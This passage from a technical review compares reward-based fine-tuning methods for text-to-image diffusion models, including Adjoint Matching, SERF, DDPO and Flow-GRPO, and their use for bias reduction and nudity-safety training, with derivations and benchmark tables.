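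Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) challenge the advice to train only the text encoder in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*. They argue that the U-Net has learned to work with the original encoder's vectors, so it may turn altered ones into incoherent images. In their results, the method of Shen and colleagues nearly removed gender imbalance on four occupations, but FID, which measures how far generated images are from a reference set (lower is better), rose from 120 to 161. Their own method adjusts both the text encoder and the U-Net, and it reached slightly better balance with an FID of 99.

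The size of this quality cost is uncertain. *LightFair* reports almost no change in FID for the same method, from 275 to 278 after gender training, though a separate aesthetic score fell from 4.78 to 4.38. The mismatch should also be smaller here than when someone edits the encoder alone, because the encoder's gradient passes through the U-Net.

Two 2026 papers apply policy gradients to newer models. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards an image in group $k$ by roughly $\log\big((N-N_k)/N_k\big)$, where $N_k$ is the number of images from that group in a batch of $N$. In a batch with 20 images of men and 4 of women, each image of a woman receives $+1.61$ and each image of a man $-1.61$. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the paper's index of balance across gender, age and race rose from 0.52 to 0.68. The paper dismisses the approach of Shen and colleagues as too resource-intensive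 and describes it as fine-tuning on balanced datasets, although that approach trains on images that the model itself generates.

In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) score a set of images by its best example of each group, so another example of a well-covered group adds little. They trained the same model with a CLIP-based judge and tested it with two others. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, racial balance rose from 0.42 to 0.66 as measured by the training judge, and from 0.29 to 0.64 and from 0.49 to 0.77 as measured by the other two. Gains this large on judges not used in training make it less likely that the model merely learned to fool the training judge. Neither paper's results on this model include the adjusted gradient, so they don't show which approach works better.

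Bias can also be reduced without changing the model. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) describes a method that generates a quick preview from each noise seed, ranks the previews and assigns male targets to one half and female targets to the other. It then steers each image towards its target during sampling. This method still gives every image its own target, but it moves the computation from training to use, where it takes about 37 seconds per image.

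## Turning the reward gradient into a target for each step

Methods such as DRaFT and DRTune keep raising the reward until someone stops the training, so the mix of images the model produces depends on when they stop. With stochastic optimal control, the theory of how best to steer a random process, the trainer first specifies the distribution the finished model should have, then derives from it a target for every sampling step. Training becomes a regression problem, much like the model's original training.

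### The distribution that training aims for

In the control view, the partly denoised image is the moving system, and the control is the change that fine-tuning makes to the network's output at each step. The trainer wants a high final reward with small changes along the way, which is the penalised objective from the first section. If the sampler's noise meets a condition explained below, the best possible model for a penalty of strength $\alpha$ samples from

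$$p^*(x_0)\propto p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_0)\,\exp\big(r(x_0)/\alpha\big).$$

In the target distribution, each image's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adjoint Matching* that reinforcement learning from human feedback sets the same target for language models.

Suppose the original model produces unsafe images for 20% of the samples from some prompt, and $r/\alpha$ is 3 lower for unsafe images than for safe ones. Reweighting cuts the unsafe share to 1.2%, and the safe images keep their relative probabilities, so the target has no mode collapse. But this gap reduces the odds of an unsafe image by the same factor for every prompt. If an adversarial prompt makes the original model produce unsafe images 99% of the time, the reweighted model still produces them 83% of the time.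 Reducing that to 1% would require a gap of about 9.2. Even perfect training can therefore leave a high attack success rate if the reference penalty is strong.

### Why the noise must erase the starting point

Adding the penalty to an arbitrary sampler doesn't lead to this distribution. The sampler draws the starting noise $x_T$ first, and fine-tuning can change only the steps that follow. The optimum is then

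$$p^*(x_T,x_0)=p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_T,x_0)\,\exp\big(r(x_0)/\alpha+V(x_T)\big),$$

where $V(x_T)$ normalises the probabilities separately for each starting noise. The reweighting takes place only among images that can follow from the same start. A deterministic sampler produces one image per start, so there is nothing to reweight. If a fifth of the starting noises lead to an unsafe image, a fifth still do at the optimum.

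Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove this bias with a memoryless noise schedule, which adds so much noise early on that the finished sample is independent of $x_T$. $V(x_T)$ is then the same for every start and disappears into the normalising constant. For a flow model, let $s_t$ be the noise level, which falls from 1 to 0 during sampling. The memoryless step is

$$x_{t-1}=x_t-h_t\Big(2v_\theta(x_t,t)+\frac{x_t}{1-s_t}\Big)+\sqrt{h_t}\,\sigma_t w_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2=\frac{2s_t}{1-s_t}.$$

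The noise scale $\sigma_t$ is infinite at the start and shrinks to zero at the finished image. The software has to shift it slightly to avoid the infinite value. The extra terms in the brackets compensate for the added noise, so the original model produces the same distribution at every noise level. The stochastic diffusion sampler in the first section is already memoryless in the limit of small steps.

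Some other schedules also make the final sample independent of its starting point, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this one lets a user switch to any other noise schedule after training, including one with no noise, and still sample from the reweighted distribution. The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

### Adjoint Matching, step by step

Each update begins by running the current model with memoryless noise and saving the states, without recording any operations for differentiation. The software then computes the reward gradient at the finished sample, $\tilde\lambda_0=\nabla r(x_0)/\alpha$, and carries it backwards through the original model:

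$$\tilde\lambda_t=\tilde\lambda_{t-1}J_t^{\mathrm{pre}},\qquad J_t^{\mathrm{pre}}=I-h_t\Big(2\,\frac{\partial v_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\partial x_t}+\frac{I}{1-s_t}\Big).$$

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this vector the lean adjoint. It gives every step a target velocity,

$$v_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_t,t)-\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\tilde\lambda_t ,$$

and the trained network learns to match it by minimising

$$\sum_t\Big\|\frac{2}{\sigma_t}\big(v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_t,t)\big)+\sigma_t\tilde\lambda_t\Big\|^2 .$$

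The states and the lean adjoint count as constants in this loss. The target has a minus sign because sampling subtracts the velocity.

The target for an early step contains the Jacobians of all the later steps, so it reflects how they will amplify, shrink or redirect a change. A detached gradient lacks this information. Yet training never backpropagates from one step of the trained model to another, because each term of the loss needs only one evaluation of the trained network at a fixed input.

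Using the original model's Jacobians in place of the trained model's is an approximation during training, but it doesn't move the optimum. Write the control as $u_t=-\tfrac{2}{\sigma_t}(v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{pre}})$. The exact backward recursion for the penalised objective, with adjoint $\lambda_t$, contains an extra term proportional to

$$\big(\sigma_t\lambda_t-u_t\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

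At the optimum, $u_t$ equals the average of $\sigma_t\lambda_t$ over all chains that pass through $x_t$, so this term averages to zero. Adjoint Matching leaves it out from the start. The regression still has the correct solution, but training takes a different path to it than descent along the full-trajectory gradient would.

To compare the two, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used each method to train a flow model on the preference score ImageReward for about the same time. They then sampled without noise and measured HPSv2, which none of the methods had trained on. The original model scored 17.9. Differentiating the penalised objective through the whole chain raised this to 19.7, and Adjoint Matching raised it to 24.5. DRaFT-1 reached 24.4, but its diversity was 27, compared with 37 for Adjoint Matching and 57 for the original model. DRaFT through 40 steps came close to Adjoint Matching on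 both measures. When they switched the memoryless noise back on, the HPSv2 score of DRaFT through 40 steps fell to 20.0, while Adjoint Matching scored 25.0.

### When the lean adjoint is valid

The original Adjoint Matching paper proposed a loss and then checked that it had the right solution. Domingo-Enrich and Han (2026), in *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle*, derive the loss from first principles. The maximum principle is a condition that every optimal control satisfies at each moment, balancing a change's immediate effect on the objective against its later effects. A classical algorithm based on this condition simulates the system forwards, solves an equation backwards, improves the control and repeats. With random noise, the backward equation has an unknown term that takes a lot of computation to find for large systems. Domingo-Enrich and Han prove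 that gradient descent on the Adjoint Matching loss follows a continuous version of this algorithm without needing that term.

The derivation also shows that the lean adjoint is correct if the amount of noise depends only on time, as it does in standard image models. If the noise also depends on the state, the omitted terms matter. In tests on processes whose noise grows with the state, keeping these terms gave a more accurate final distribution. The theory also treats the control as an arbitrary smooth function, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular neural network will reach the optimum.

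The classical algorithm can diverge when its updates are too large. Domingo-Enrich and Han therefore suggest keeping each updated model close to the current one, much as Tang and colleagues did with robot policies.

### Adjoint Matching without noise

*Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to the deterministic sampler that most flow models use. This gives up the exact reweighted distribution but avoids the very large noise at the start of the memoryless chain. The paper also truncates the method by carrying the reward gradient back through only the last few steps and training only those steps. It replaces the usual squared penalty on the control with higher powers, which spread the correction more evenly over the steps.

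FLUX.2-Klein-4B was fine-tuned on HPSv2 with 20 sampling steps. The table shows the versions with the squared penalty. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between images from the same prompt.

| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Diversity | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.290 | 1.07 | 0.505 | |
| Adjoint through all 20 steps | 0.382 | 1.16 | 0.449 | 345 |
| Adjoint through the last 3 | 0.422 | 1.51 | 0.454 | 65 |
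| Adjoint through the last step | 0.413 | 1.47 | 0.448 | 32 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 1.56 | 0.401 | 25 |

Carrying the gradient through the whole chain took ten times as long as stopping after one step and gave lower scores on both preference measures. It scored higher only on aesthetics. Results were similar on a smaller ImageNet model.

The theoretical case for truncation is weaker. Guo and colleagues analyse a one-dimensional example in which the strongest correction comes late in the chain only if the starting noise has a larger variance than the data. If the variances are equal, the correction is strongest exactly halfway through. The experiments support truncation for preference rewards, but the example gives no reason to expect truncation to work for a reward that depends on layout.

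### Choosing a different target distribution

The reweighting formula can also be solved for the reward. If the trainer wants the distribution $q$, the ideal reward at $\alpha=1$ is $\log\big(q(x)/p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)\big)$. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) estimates this ratio by training a classifier to tell real images from the model's own. The classifier's logit, which is its output before conversion to a probability, then serves as the reward for Adjoint Matching. On the ImageNet model SiT, this cut FID from 9.38 to 2.62.

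A safety trainer could use a collection of acceptable images as $q$ instead of training against a detector for unsafe ones, though Beltran-Velez and colleagues didn't try this. Their classifier's only inputs are features from a frozen network, so the method can correct only the differences those features capture and would leave unsafe content that they barely reflect.

Another option is to add a penalty on the output distribution $p$ itself, as in the distribution-based regularisation of Passaro and colleagues mentioned earlier. The added term $\mathcal R(p)$ measures a property of that distribution. Its derivative with respect to $p$ turns into a correction to each image's reward:

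$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}(x)=r(x)-\eta\,\frac{\delta\mathcal R}{\delta p}(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. To encourage diversity, for example, $\mathcal R$ can be half the squared length of $m$, the average feature vector of the images for a prompt. The correction is then $-\eta\,z(x)^\top m$, with $z(x)$ the image's own feature vector, so an image loses reward for resembling the rest of its group. The correction is just a number attached to each sample, and no gradient passes through the feature network.

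In the reported tests, the correction increased training time by 1% to 7% compared with runs that used only the usual reference penalty. In safety training, it could preserve variety in the outputs for harmless prompts.

### One loss for many methods

Lee and colleagues show that most of the gradient methods described so far are regressions of this kind. Their framework, Reward Score Matching, uses the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images, which a fixed formula converts to and from a noise or velocity prediction. The common loss is

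$$\mathbb{E}\Big[C_t\Big(\big\|s_\theta-(s_{\mathrm{pre}}+\gamma_t\Psi_t)\big\|^2+D_t\big\|s_\theta-s_{\mathrm{old}}\big\|^2\Big)\Big],$$

where $s_\theta$, $s_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{old}}$ are the scores of the current model, the original model and the model before the update. The guidance $\Psi_t$ should be the direction in which a small change to $x_t$ most improves the expected outcome. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large model, so each method uses an estimate.

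| Method | Estimate of the guidance |
|---|---|
| ReFL | Reward gradient at the endpoint estimate |
| VGG-Flow | The same gradient, carried back through the endpoint estimate, plus a learned correction |
| DRaFT-K | Gradient from the finished image for the last $K$ steps, zero for the rest |
| Adjoint Matching | Lean adjoint |
| Policy gradients | Reward multiplied by the noise drawn at that step |

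The other coefficients set how strongly each step follows the guidance and how far one update may move the model.

The endpoint estimate is unreliable early in the chain, a weakness shared by all the methods that rely on it. These methods give noisy steps little weight, which hides the problem on aesthetic rewards, where late steps matter most. VGG-Flow trains a small extra network to correct the error, but Lee and colleagues found its contribution negligible.

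Lee and colleagues replaced the estimate with the reward gradient at the finished image, applied it unchanged at each sampled step, and gave the noisy steps more weight. Rewards rose substantially faster on prompts that tested composition as well as appearance. They say their redesigns don't eliminate reward hacking.

### SERF: one gradient for every noise level

Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, simplify this further. Their method, SERF, generates an image with the ordinary deterministic sampler and computes its reward gradient once. It then mixes the image with fresh noise at a random level $s$,

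$$x_s=(1-s)\,x_0+s\,\varepsilon,$$

and trains the network at $x_s$ on the loss

$$\big\|v_\theta(x_s,s)-v_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_s,s)+\beta\,\nabla r(x_0)\big\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward. Adjoint Matching multiplies the reward gradient by a long product of Jacobians, and SERF replaces that product with the identity. It also needs no saved chain, so one image can supply as many training states as the trainer wants.

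Passaro and colleagues give conditions under which this still points roughly the right way. Suppose that, given a noisy state $x$, the finished sample follows a Gaussian with mean $T(x)$ and the same variance in every direction and for every $x$. Suppose also that the Jacobian of $T$ has a positive-definite symmetric part, meaning that it never turns a direction by 90 degrees or more. The exact gradient of the expected reward is then $J_T^\top\hat G$, where $\hat G$ is the average reward gradient over the samples that can follow from $x$. Its inner product with $\hat G$ is

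$$\hat G^\top J_T\,\hat G>0$$

whenever $\hat G$ isn't zero, so a small enough step along $\hat G$ raises the expected reward.

Real images don't meet the Gaussian condition. A very noisy state might become a picture of a dog or of an empty street, and no single Gaussian describes both. The paper therefore presents the result as motivation, not as a guarantee for the algorithm.

They also measured the alignment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With about 15% of the noise left, the averaged endpoint gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with an independent estimate of the true gradient. That is well above chance for 65,000 dimensions, but the match is far from exact. At high noise levels, two estimates of the true gradient disagreed, so they couldn't determine how good the approximation is for the steps that set the layout.

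SERF also trains those steps less often. It draws noise levels with probability proportional to $1-s$, so 4% of the training states come from the noisiest fifth of the range. That is still far more than FlowBP-Sparse gives its first steps on FLUX.1-dev.

In the 25-step example, Adjoint Matching uses 25 units of compute for sampling. Carrying the gradient back through the original model takes a forward pass and a backward pass at each step. The backward pass takes about 1 unit instead of 2 because it needs no parameter gradients, so the two passes use 50 units over the 25 steps. Training all 25 steps uses another 75. SERF with four noisy copies of each image uses 25 units for sampling, 4 for the original model's velocities and 12 for training.

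| Method | Computation | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain with checkpointing | 100 units | 10 GB |
| Adjoint Matching, training all steps | 150 units | 10 GB |
| Adjoint Matching, training four steps | 87 units | 10 GB |
| Adjoint Matching, truncated to the last four | 45 units | 10 GB |
| SERF, four noisy copies | 41 units | 10 GB |
| SERF, images sampled in five steps | 21 units | 10 GB |

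Adjoint Matching can therefore take more computation per update than full backpropagation. Its advantages are a stable regression loss and a known optimum.

### What accurate transport adds

Passaro and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at nearly the same reward, so that none would look better because it had trained less. The table shows the models trained on PickScore. FID here measures the distance from the original model's images for the same prompts, so lower means less drift. The GenEval scores come from a subset of 200 prompts.

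| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | FID | Diversity | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.54 | 0.97 | 63.3 | | 0.128 | |
| DRaFT-LV | 23.42 | 1.04 | 56.1 | 221.3 | 0.063 | 32.6 |
| VGG-Flow | 23.37 | 1.09 | 63.2 | 180.7 | 0.102 | 127.1 |
| Adjoint Matching | 23.31 | 1.43 | 70.8 | 191.6 | 0.059 | 73.3 |
| Reward Score Matching | 23.42 | 1.15 | 64.9 | 172.6 | 0.097 | 9.0 |
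| SERF | 23.45 | 1.21 | 69.0 | 144.9 | 0.095 | 8.9 |

SERF drifted least and kept much more variety than Adjoint Matching or DRaFT-LV. Adjoint Matching needed about 8 times as much training time as SERF to reach a comparable gain in PickScore, and about 13 times as much for HPSv2.1 in a separate set of runs.

But Adjoint Matching had the best ImageReward and GenEval scores, although it was trained on neither. Accurate transport might therefore help the model improve on metrics other than the training reward. The evidence is mixed, because after training on HPSv2.1, SERF had the higher GenEval score (67.4 to 60.8), though Adjoint Matching had also reached a lower training reward by then.

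Adjoint Matching and SERF differ in sampling as well as transport. Adjoint Matching samples with heavy noise and trains on the states it visits, while SERF samples without noise and trains on newly made states. When Passaro and colleagues gave SERF a noisy sampler and trained it on the visited states, it drifted more, lost diversity and scored higher on ImageReward at a similar HPSv2.1 score. Adjoint Matching shows the same pattern in the table, so the sampler may explain much of the difference.

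The comparison with Reward Score Matching is cleaner, since both methods replace the transport with the identity. In a controlled version with preference rewards that changed only the training states, freshly noised images gave clearly better results than states from the sampling chain. The suggested explanation is that freshly noised images look more like the states the model saw in its original training. The benefit of accurate transport for preference rewards remains unproven.

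That conclusion may not carry over to safety training, because none of these methods used a safety reward. Their rewards were for preference, aesthetics, composition, text rendering, realism or image compression. Transporting the gradient accurately would matter most where later steps redirect an early change, for instance if a shift that first makes a figure look clothed ends up changing its pose. A direct test would use a safety classifier as the reward and compare passing its gradient through the original model's Jacobians with applying it directly to each step, keeping the sampler, training states and step weights fixed.

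## Policy gradients and reward weighting

Most of the methods described so far need the gradient of the reward with respect to the image. Detection counts, commercial moderation services and human reviewers don't provide one, but a policy gradient can use their scores directly.

### Deriving the policy gradient

The sampler must add fresh noise at each step, so that every step has a probability. For a prompt $c$, the probability of a whole chain is then

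$$p_\theta(x_0,\dots,x_T\mid c)=p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c).$$

The expected reward averages $r(x_0)$ over all chains, weighted by this probability. To differentiate it, one uses $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its term disappears:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r(x_0)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

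The baseline $b$ can be anything that doesn't depend on the sampled image, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) notes. The average reward for the prompt is a common choice. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities add up to 1 and the sum of log-probability gradients therefore averages to zero.

If a step has mean $\mu_\theta$ and adds noise $\sigma_t w_t$, its term in the sum is

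$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,w_t^\top\frac{\partial\mu_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The update moves each step's mean towards the noise drawn at that step if the image scores above the baseline, and away from it if the image scores below. The update contains no step Jacobians, and its only input from the judge is a single number.

A two-step chain shows why reward weighting works on average and why it is noisy. Suppose the first step chooses a safe or an unsafe composition, and the second chooses red or blue colouring, with each option having probability 0.5. The judge gives a reward of 1 to a safe composition and 0 to an unsafe one, regardless of colour, and the baseline is 0.5. Each step has its own parameter, the log-odds of "safe" for the first and of "red" for the second, so the gradient of the step's log-probability is $+0.5$ if that option is chosen and $-0.5$ if it isn't.

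| Image | Reward minus baseline | Composition term | Colour term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, red | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Safe, blue | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Unsafe, red | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Unsafe, blue | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | | +0.25 | 0 |

The averages equal the true gradient, so the estimate is unbiased. But each image gives the colour step a term as large as the composition step's, although colour had no effect on the reward. In a 25-step chain with one decisive step and 24 irrelevant ones, the random terms together are about five times as large as the useful term. Averaging over 24 images only reduces the random terms to the size of the useful one.

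Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve the reward. The basic policy gradient does this only through averaging. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the usual formula gives every step of a chain the same value.

### DDPO and DPOK

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied this gradient to Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the name DDPO. In its basic form, each batch of images supports only one update, because the formula holds only for samples from the current model. A second version reuses the batch by multiplying each step's term by the ratio

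$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the images. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, a technique from proximal policy optimization (PPO).

One reward in "Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" was the image's size as a JPEG file, which doesn't have a useful gradient. Another was how well a vision-language model's description of the image matched the prompt. The training prompts for this second reward covered 45 animals and three activities, and the improvement carried over to new animals, everyday objects and a new activity, taking an exam.

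The original model never succeeded at some training prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues note that the model would probably never have improved on such a prompt if trained on it alone, because it would have had no reward to learn from. The same difficulty arises in safety training when a prompt always produces unsafe images.

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) developed a similar method at the same time and added a reference penalty. It uses a policy gradient rather than backpropagation through the chain, because backpropagation takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. The penalty is the sum of step-wise KL divergences given in the first section. The paper proves that this sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' finished images, which would be too hard to compute directly.

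On 183 varied prompts, DPOK raised the ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35. In a test on one prompt, training without the penalty could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. A policy gradient can also change the subject of a picture. The original model tended to draw whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", but after Fan and colleagues trained it on that prompt, it learned to draw flowers.

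### Why a flow sampler needs noise

In a deterministic flow sampler, each state has just one possible successor, so a policy gradient has no alternatives to make more or less likely. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore adds noise to each step and corrects the velocity to compensate. With $s_t$ for the noise level, as in the previous section, the step is

$$x_{t-1}=x_t-h_t\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2s_t}\big(x_t+(1-s_t)v_\theta\big)\Big]+\sqrt{h_t}\,\sigma_t w_t,\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}}.$$

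Setting $a=0$ recovers the deterministic sampler, and setting $a=\sqrt2$ gives the memoryless step from Adjoint Matching. Between these values, $a$ controls how widely the model explores.

The other half of the name stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which researchers first developed for language models. The sampler generates a group of images for one prompt, and each image's advantage replaces the reward minus the baseline:

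$$\hat A^i=\frac{r^i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one image in a group of 16 is safe and scores 1 while the others score 0, it gets an advantage of $+3.9$ and each of the others gets $-0.26$. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a yes-or-no judge, this happens in 85% of groups for a prompt that produces unsafe images 99% of the time, so a graded score, which can differ between unsafe images, is more useful.

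### Limiting each update

Clipping is supposed to keep the new model close to the one that generated the images. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, show that it does this poorly. Let $d$ be the change in a step's mean and $\sigma$ the scale of its noise. The log of the ratio is then

$$\log\rho_t=\frac{w_t^\top d}{\sigma}-\frac{\|d\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The last term is the negative KL divergence between the old and new steps, and the term before it is random. If $\|d\|/\sigma=0.1$, the divergence is 0.005 and the random term has a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio then falls outside 0.9 to 1.1 for about a third of samples, although the model has changed by the same amount for all of them.

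Flow-DPPO uses the divergence itself, which takes almost no extra computation because both steps are Gaussian. It blocks a step's update only if the divergence already exceeds a threshold and the update would move the model further away. In Ping and colleagues' tests, Flow-DPPO could also reuse each batch for two updates without the stalling or decline seen with clipping.

### Weighting finished samples

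Reward-weighted regression is a simpler approach. It generates images, scores them, adds fresh noise to them and trains the network with its original denoising loss, counting each image in proportion to

$$w(x_0)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,r(x_0)\big).$$

A cruder version keeps the images that pass a threshold and discards the rest. Neither needs step probabilities or a stored chain.

In theory, one round with $\beta=1/\alpha$ produces the reweighted distribution from the previous section. In that section's example, reweighting cut the unsafe share for an adversarial prompt only from 99% to 83%. Two more rounds, each using images from the latest model, would cut it to 20% and then 1%. Black and colleagues explain that the match is only approximate in practice because the denoising loss only bounds the likelihood. In their tests on image compression and aesthetic quality, DDPO reached higher rewards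 than reward weighting with the same number of calls to the judge.

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) also trains on noised finished images, but learns from the bad ones instead of discarding them or giving them little weight. It treats the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability that an image is good. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) sets out the mathematics compactly. From the trained velocity $v_\theta$ and the old one $v_{\text{old}}$, the method constructs

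$$v^+=(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta,$$

and minimises

$$r\,\|v^+-(\varepsilon-x_0)\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--(\varepsilon-x_0)\|^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the added noise and $\varepsilon-x_0$ is the usual flow-matching target. At the start of an update, an image with $r=1$ pulls $v_\theta$ towards its target and one with $r=0$ pushes it away. At $r=0.5$ the two effects cancel.

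*DiffusionNFT* reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO. Ping and colleagues compared final results on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, after training on several rewards at once. Drift is the KL divergence from the original model, in units of 0.001.

| Method | SD 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-Klein-base | Drift, SD 3.5 | Drift, FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.4 | 25.4 | | |
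| Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 46.8 | 3.81 | 0.79 |
| DiffusionNFT | 42.5 | 47.3 | | |
| Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 57.7 | 2.49 | 0.49 |

Flow-DPPO gained more while moving less from the original model. None of these rewards concerned safety.

### What a policy gradient costs

In the 25-step example, sampling takes 25 units. The software saves the states, then recomputes and differentiates each step separately, which takes 75 more units and 10 GB.

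| Method | Computation per image | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, all steps | 100 units | 10 GB |
| Policy gradient, three passes over the same images | 250 units | 10 GB |
| Policy gradient, last four steps | 37 units | 10 GB |
| Reward-weighted regression, four noisy copies | 37 units | 10 GB |
| DiffusionNFT, four noisy copies | 41 units | 10 GB |

One policy-gradient pass therefore takes as much computation as full backpropagation with checkpointing, though it doesn't need to differentiate the decoder or the judge. The number of images makes a larger difference. A group of 16 images takes 1,600 units of computation for one prompt, whereas DRaFT-1 gets a usable gradient from a single image with 27 units.

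Trainers can truncate a policy gradient too. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) found that training only the last few denoising steps is often enough in robot control. *DOLLAR* (2024), a paper on few-step video generation, limited its policy-gradient baseline to two steps to save memory.

### SafeDiffusion-R1: a steered reward

*SafeDiffusion-R1* uses GRPO to reduce nudity in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It trains a low-rank adapter with 2.4 million parameters on about 1,900 prompts for nude images and 7,100 harmless prompts about object counts, positions and colours. The 16 images in each group start from the same noise, and training makes three passes of updates over each batch.

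The reward is the dot product of an image vector and a prompt vector from HPSv2. For an unsafe prompt, this would reward unsafe images, so the method shifts the prompt vector toward a safety direction $u$. This direction is the average vector of a few safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", minus the average for a few explicit phrases, scaled to length 1. If the prompt vector $z$ points away from $u$, the reward uses $z+0.5u$, rescaled to length 1. The generator still receives the original prompt, so it learns to produce safe images for unsafe prompts.

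The tests used the I2P benchmark. Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, was not used in training. The detection totals include feet, bellies and armpits, so the table also lists the more serious detections separately.

| Measure | Untrained | Main version | "Unsafe Anchor" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Breasts, genitals and buttocks only | 304 | 4 | 3 |
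| Inappropriate according to Q16 | 48.9% | 18.1% | 33.4% |

The 15 detections quoted in the first section come from the "Unsafe Anchor" version, which penalises unsafe images without using safe phrases. The paper's abstract gives this figure alongside the 18.1%, but no single model achieved both. The main version is better overall, because the two versions hardly differ on the serious detections. Although its unsafe training prompts were all about nudity, the violence rate fell from 46.3% to 17.3% and the hate rate from 44.2% to 16.0%. But Q16 and HPSv2 both build on CLIP, so they may share some mistakes.

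The GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, partly because the training prompts resembled the benchmark. Training on nudity prompts alone raised it to 44.1%. But FID on ordinary captions worsened from 37 to 52, more than with several older erasure methods, which the paper attributes to training on generated images. The choice of phrases also matters greatly, since a version with more varied safe phrases scored only 10.8 on GenEval.

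Training skipped the ten noisiest of the 50 steps. In the newer models Yu and Lu measured, much of the layout forms in that part of the chain. Nudity still almost disappeared, possibly because the adapter also acts in the skipped steps. The change held across nine samplers, including deterministic ones, which meets one requirement for robustness. These tests didn't include adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning.

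### A small policy with step-wise rewards

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* leaves the generator frozen and trains a separate policy network with about 0.8 million parameters. Every five steps of a 50-step chain, the policy reads summary statistics of the current state and chooses a strength $a_t$ between 0 and 1. The sampler then uses the noise prediction

$$\tilde\epsilon_t=\epsilon_t-3\,a_t\,d_t .$$

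The method finds $d_t$ by comparing how the user's prompt and an unsafe prompt change the network's prediction. It keeps only the components that both prompts change in the same direction, so the correction mostly leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

The policy gets a reward each time it acts:

$$r_t=\lambda(t)\big(\hat s_{\text{before}}-\hat s_{\text{after}}\big)-\text{costs}.$$

Here $\hat s$ is an unsafe-content score for the endpoint estimate, and the penalties discourage strong actions and large departures from the original chain. Calling NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service at every step would be slow, so a small network, the probe, learns to predict their combined score. A final reward adds scores for aesthetic quality and prompt match, and subtracts the finished image's unsafe score.

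Scoring each step addresses credit assignment directly. In the two-step example, a score taken after the first step would reward the composition immediately, and the colour step would receive no reward, so the colour's random term would disappear.

The tests used 647 unsafe prompts from I2P, none of them from the training set, and adversarial versions made with four published attacks. The table shows the share of images that the two training detectors judged unsafe. SAFREE is one of the strongest existing methods in the comparison.

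| Generator | Prompts | No protection | SAFREE | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SD 1.5 | Adversarial | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| SD 2.0 | Ordinary | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| SD 2.0 | Adversarial | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| SD 3.0 | Ordinary | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| SD 3.0 | Adversarial | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

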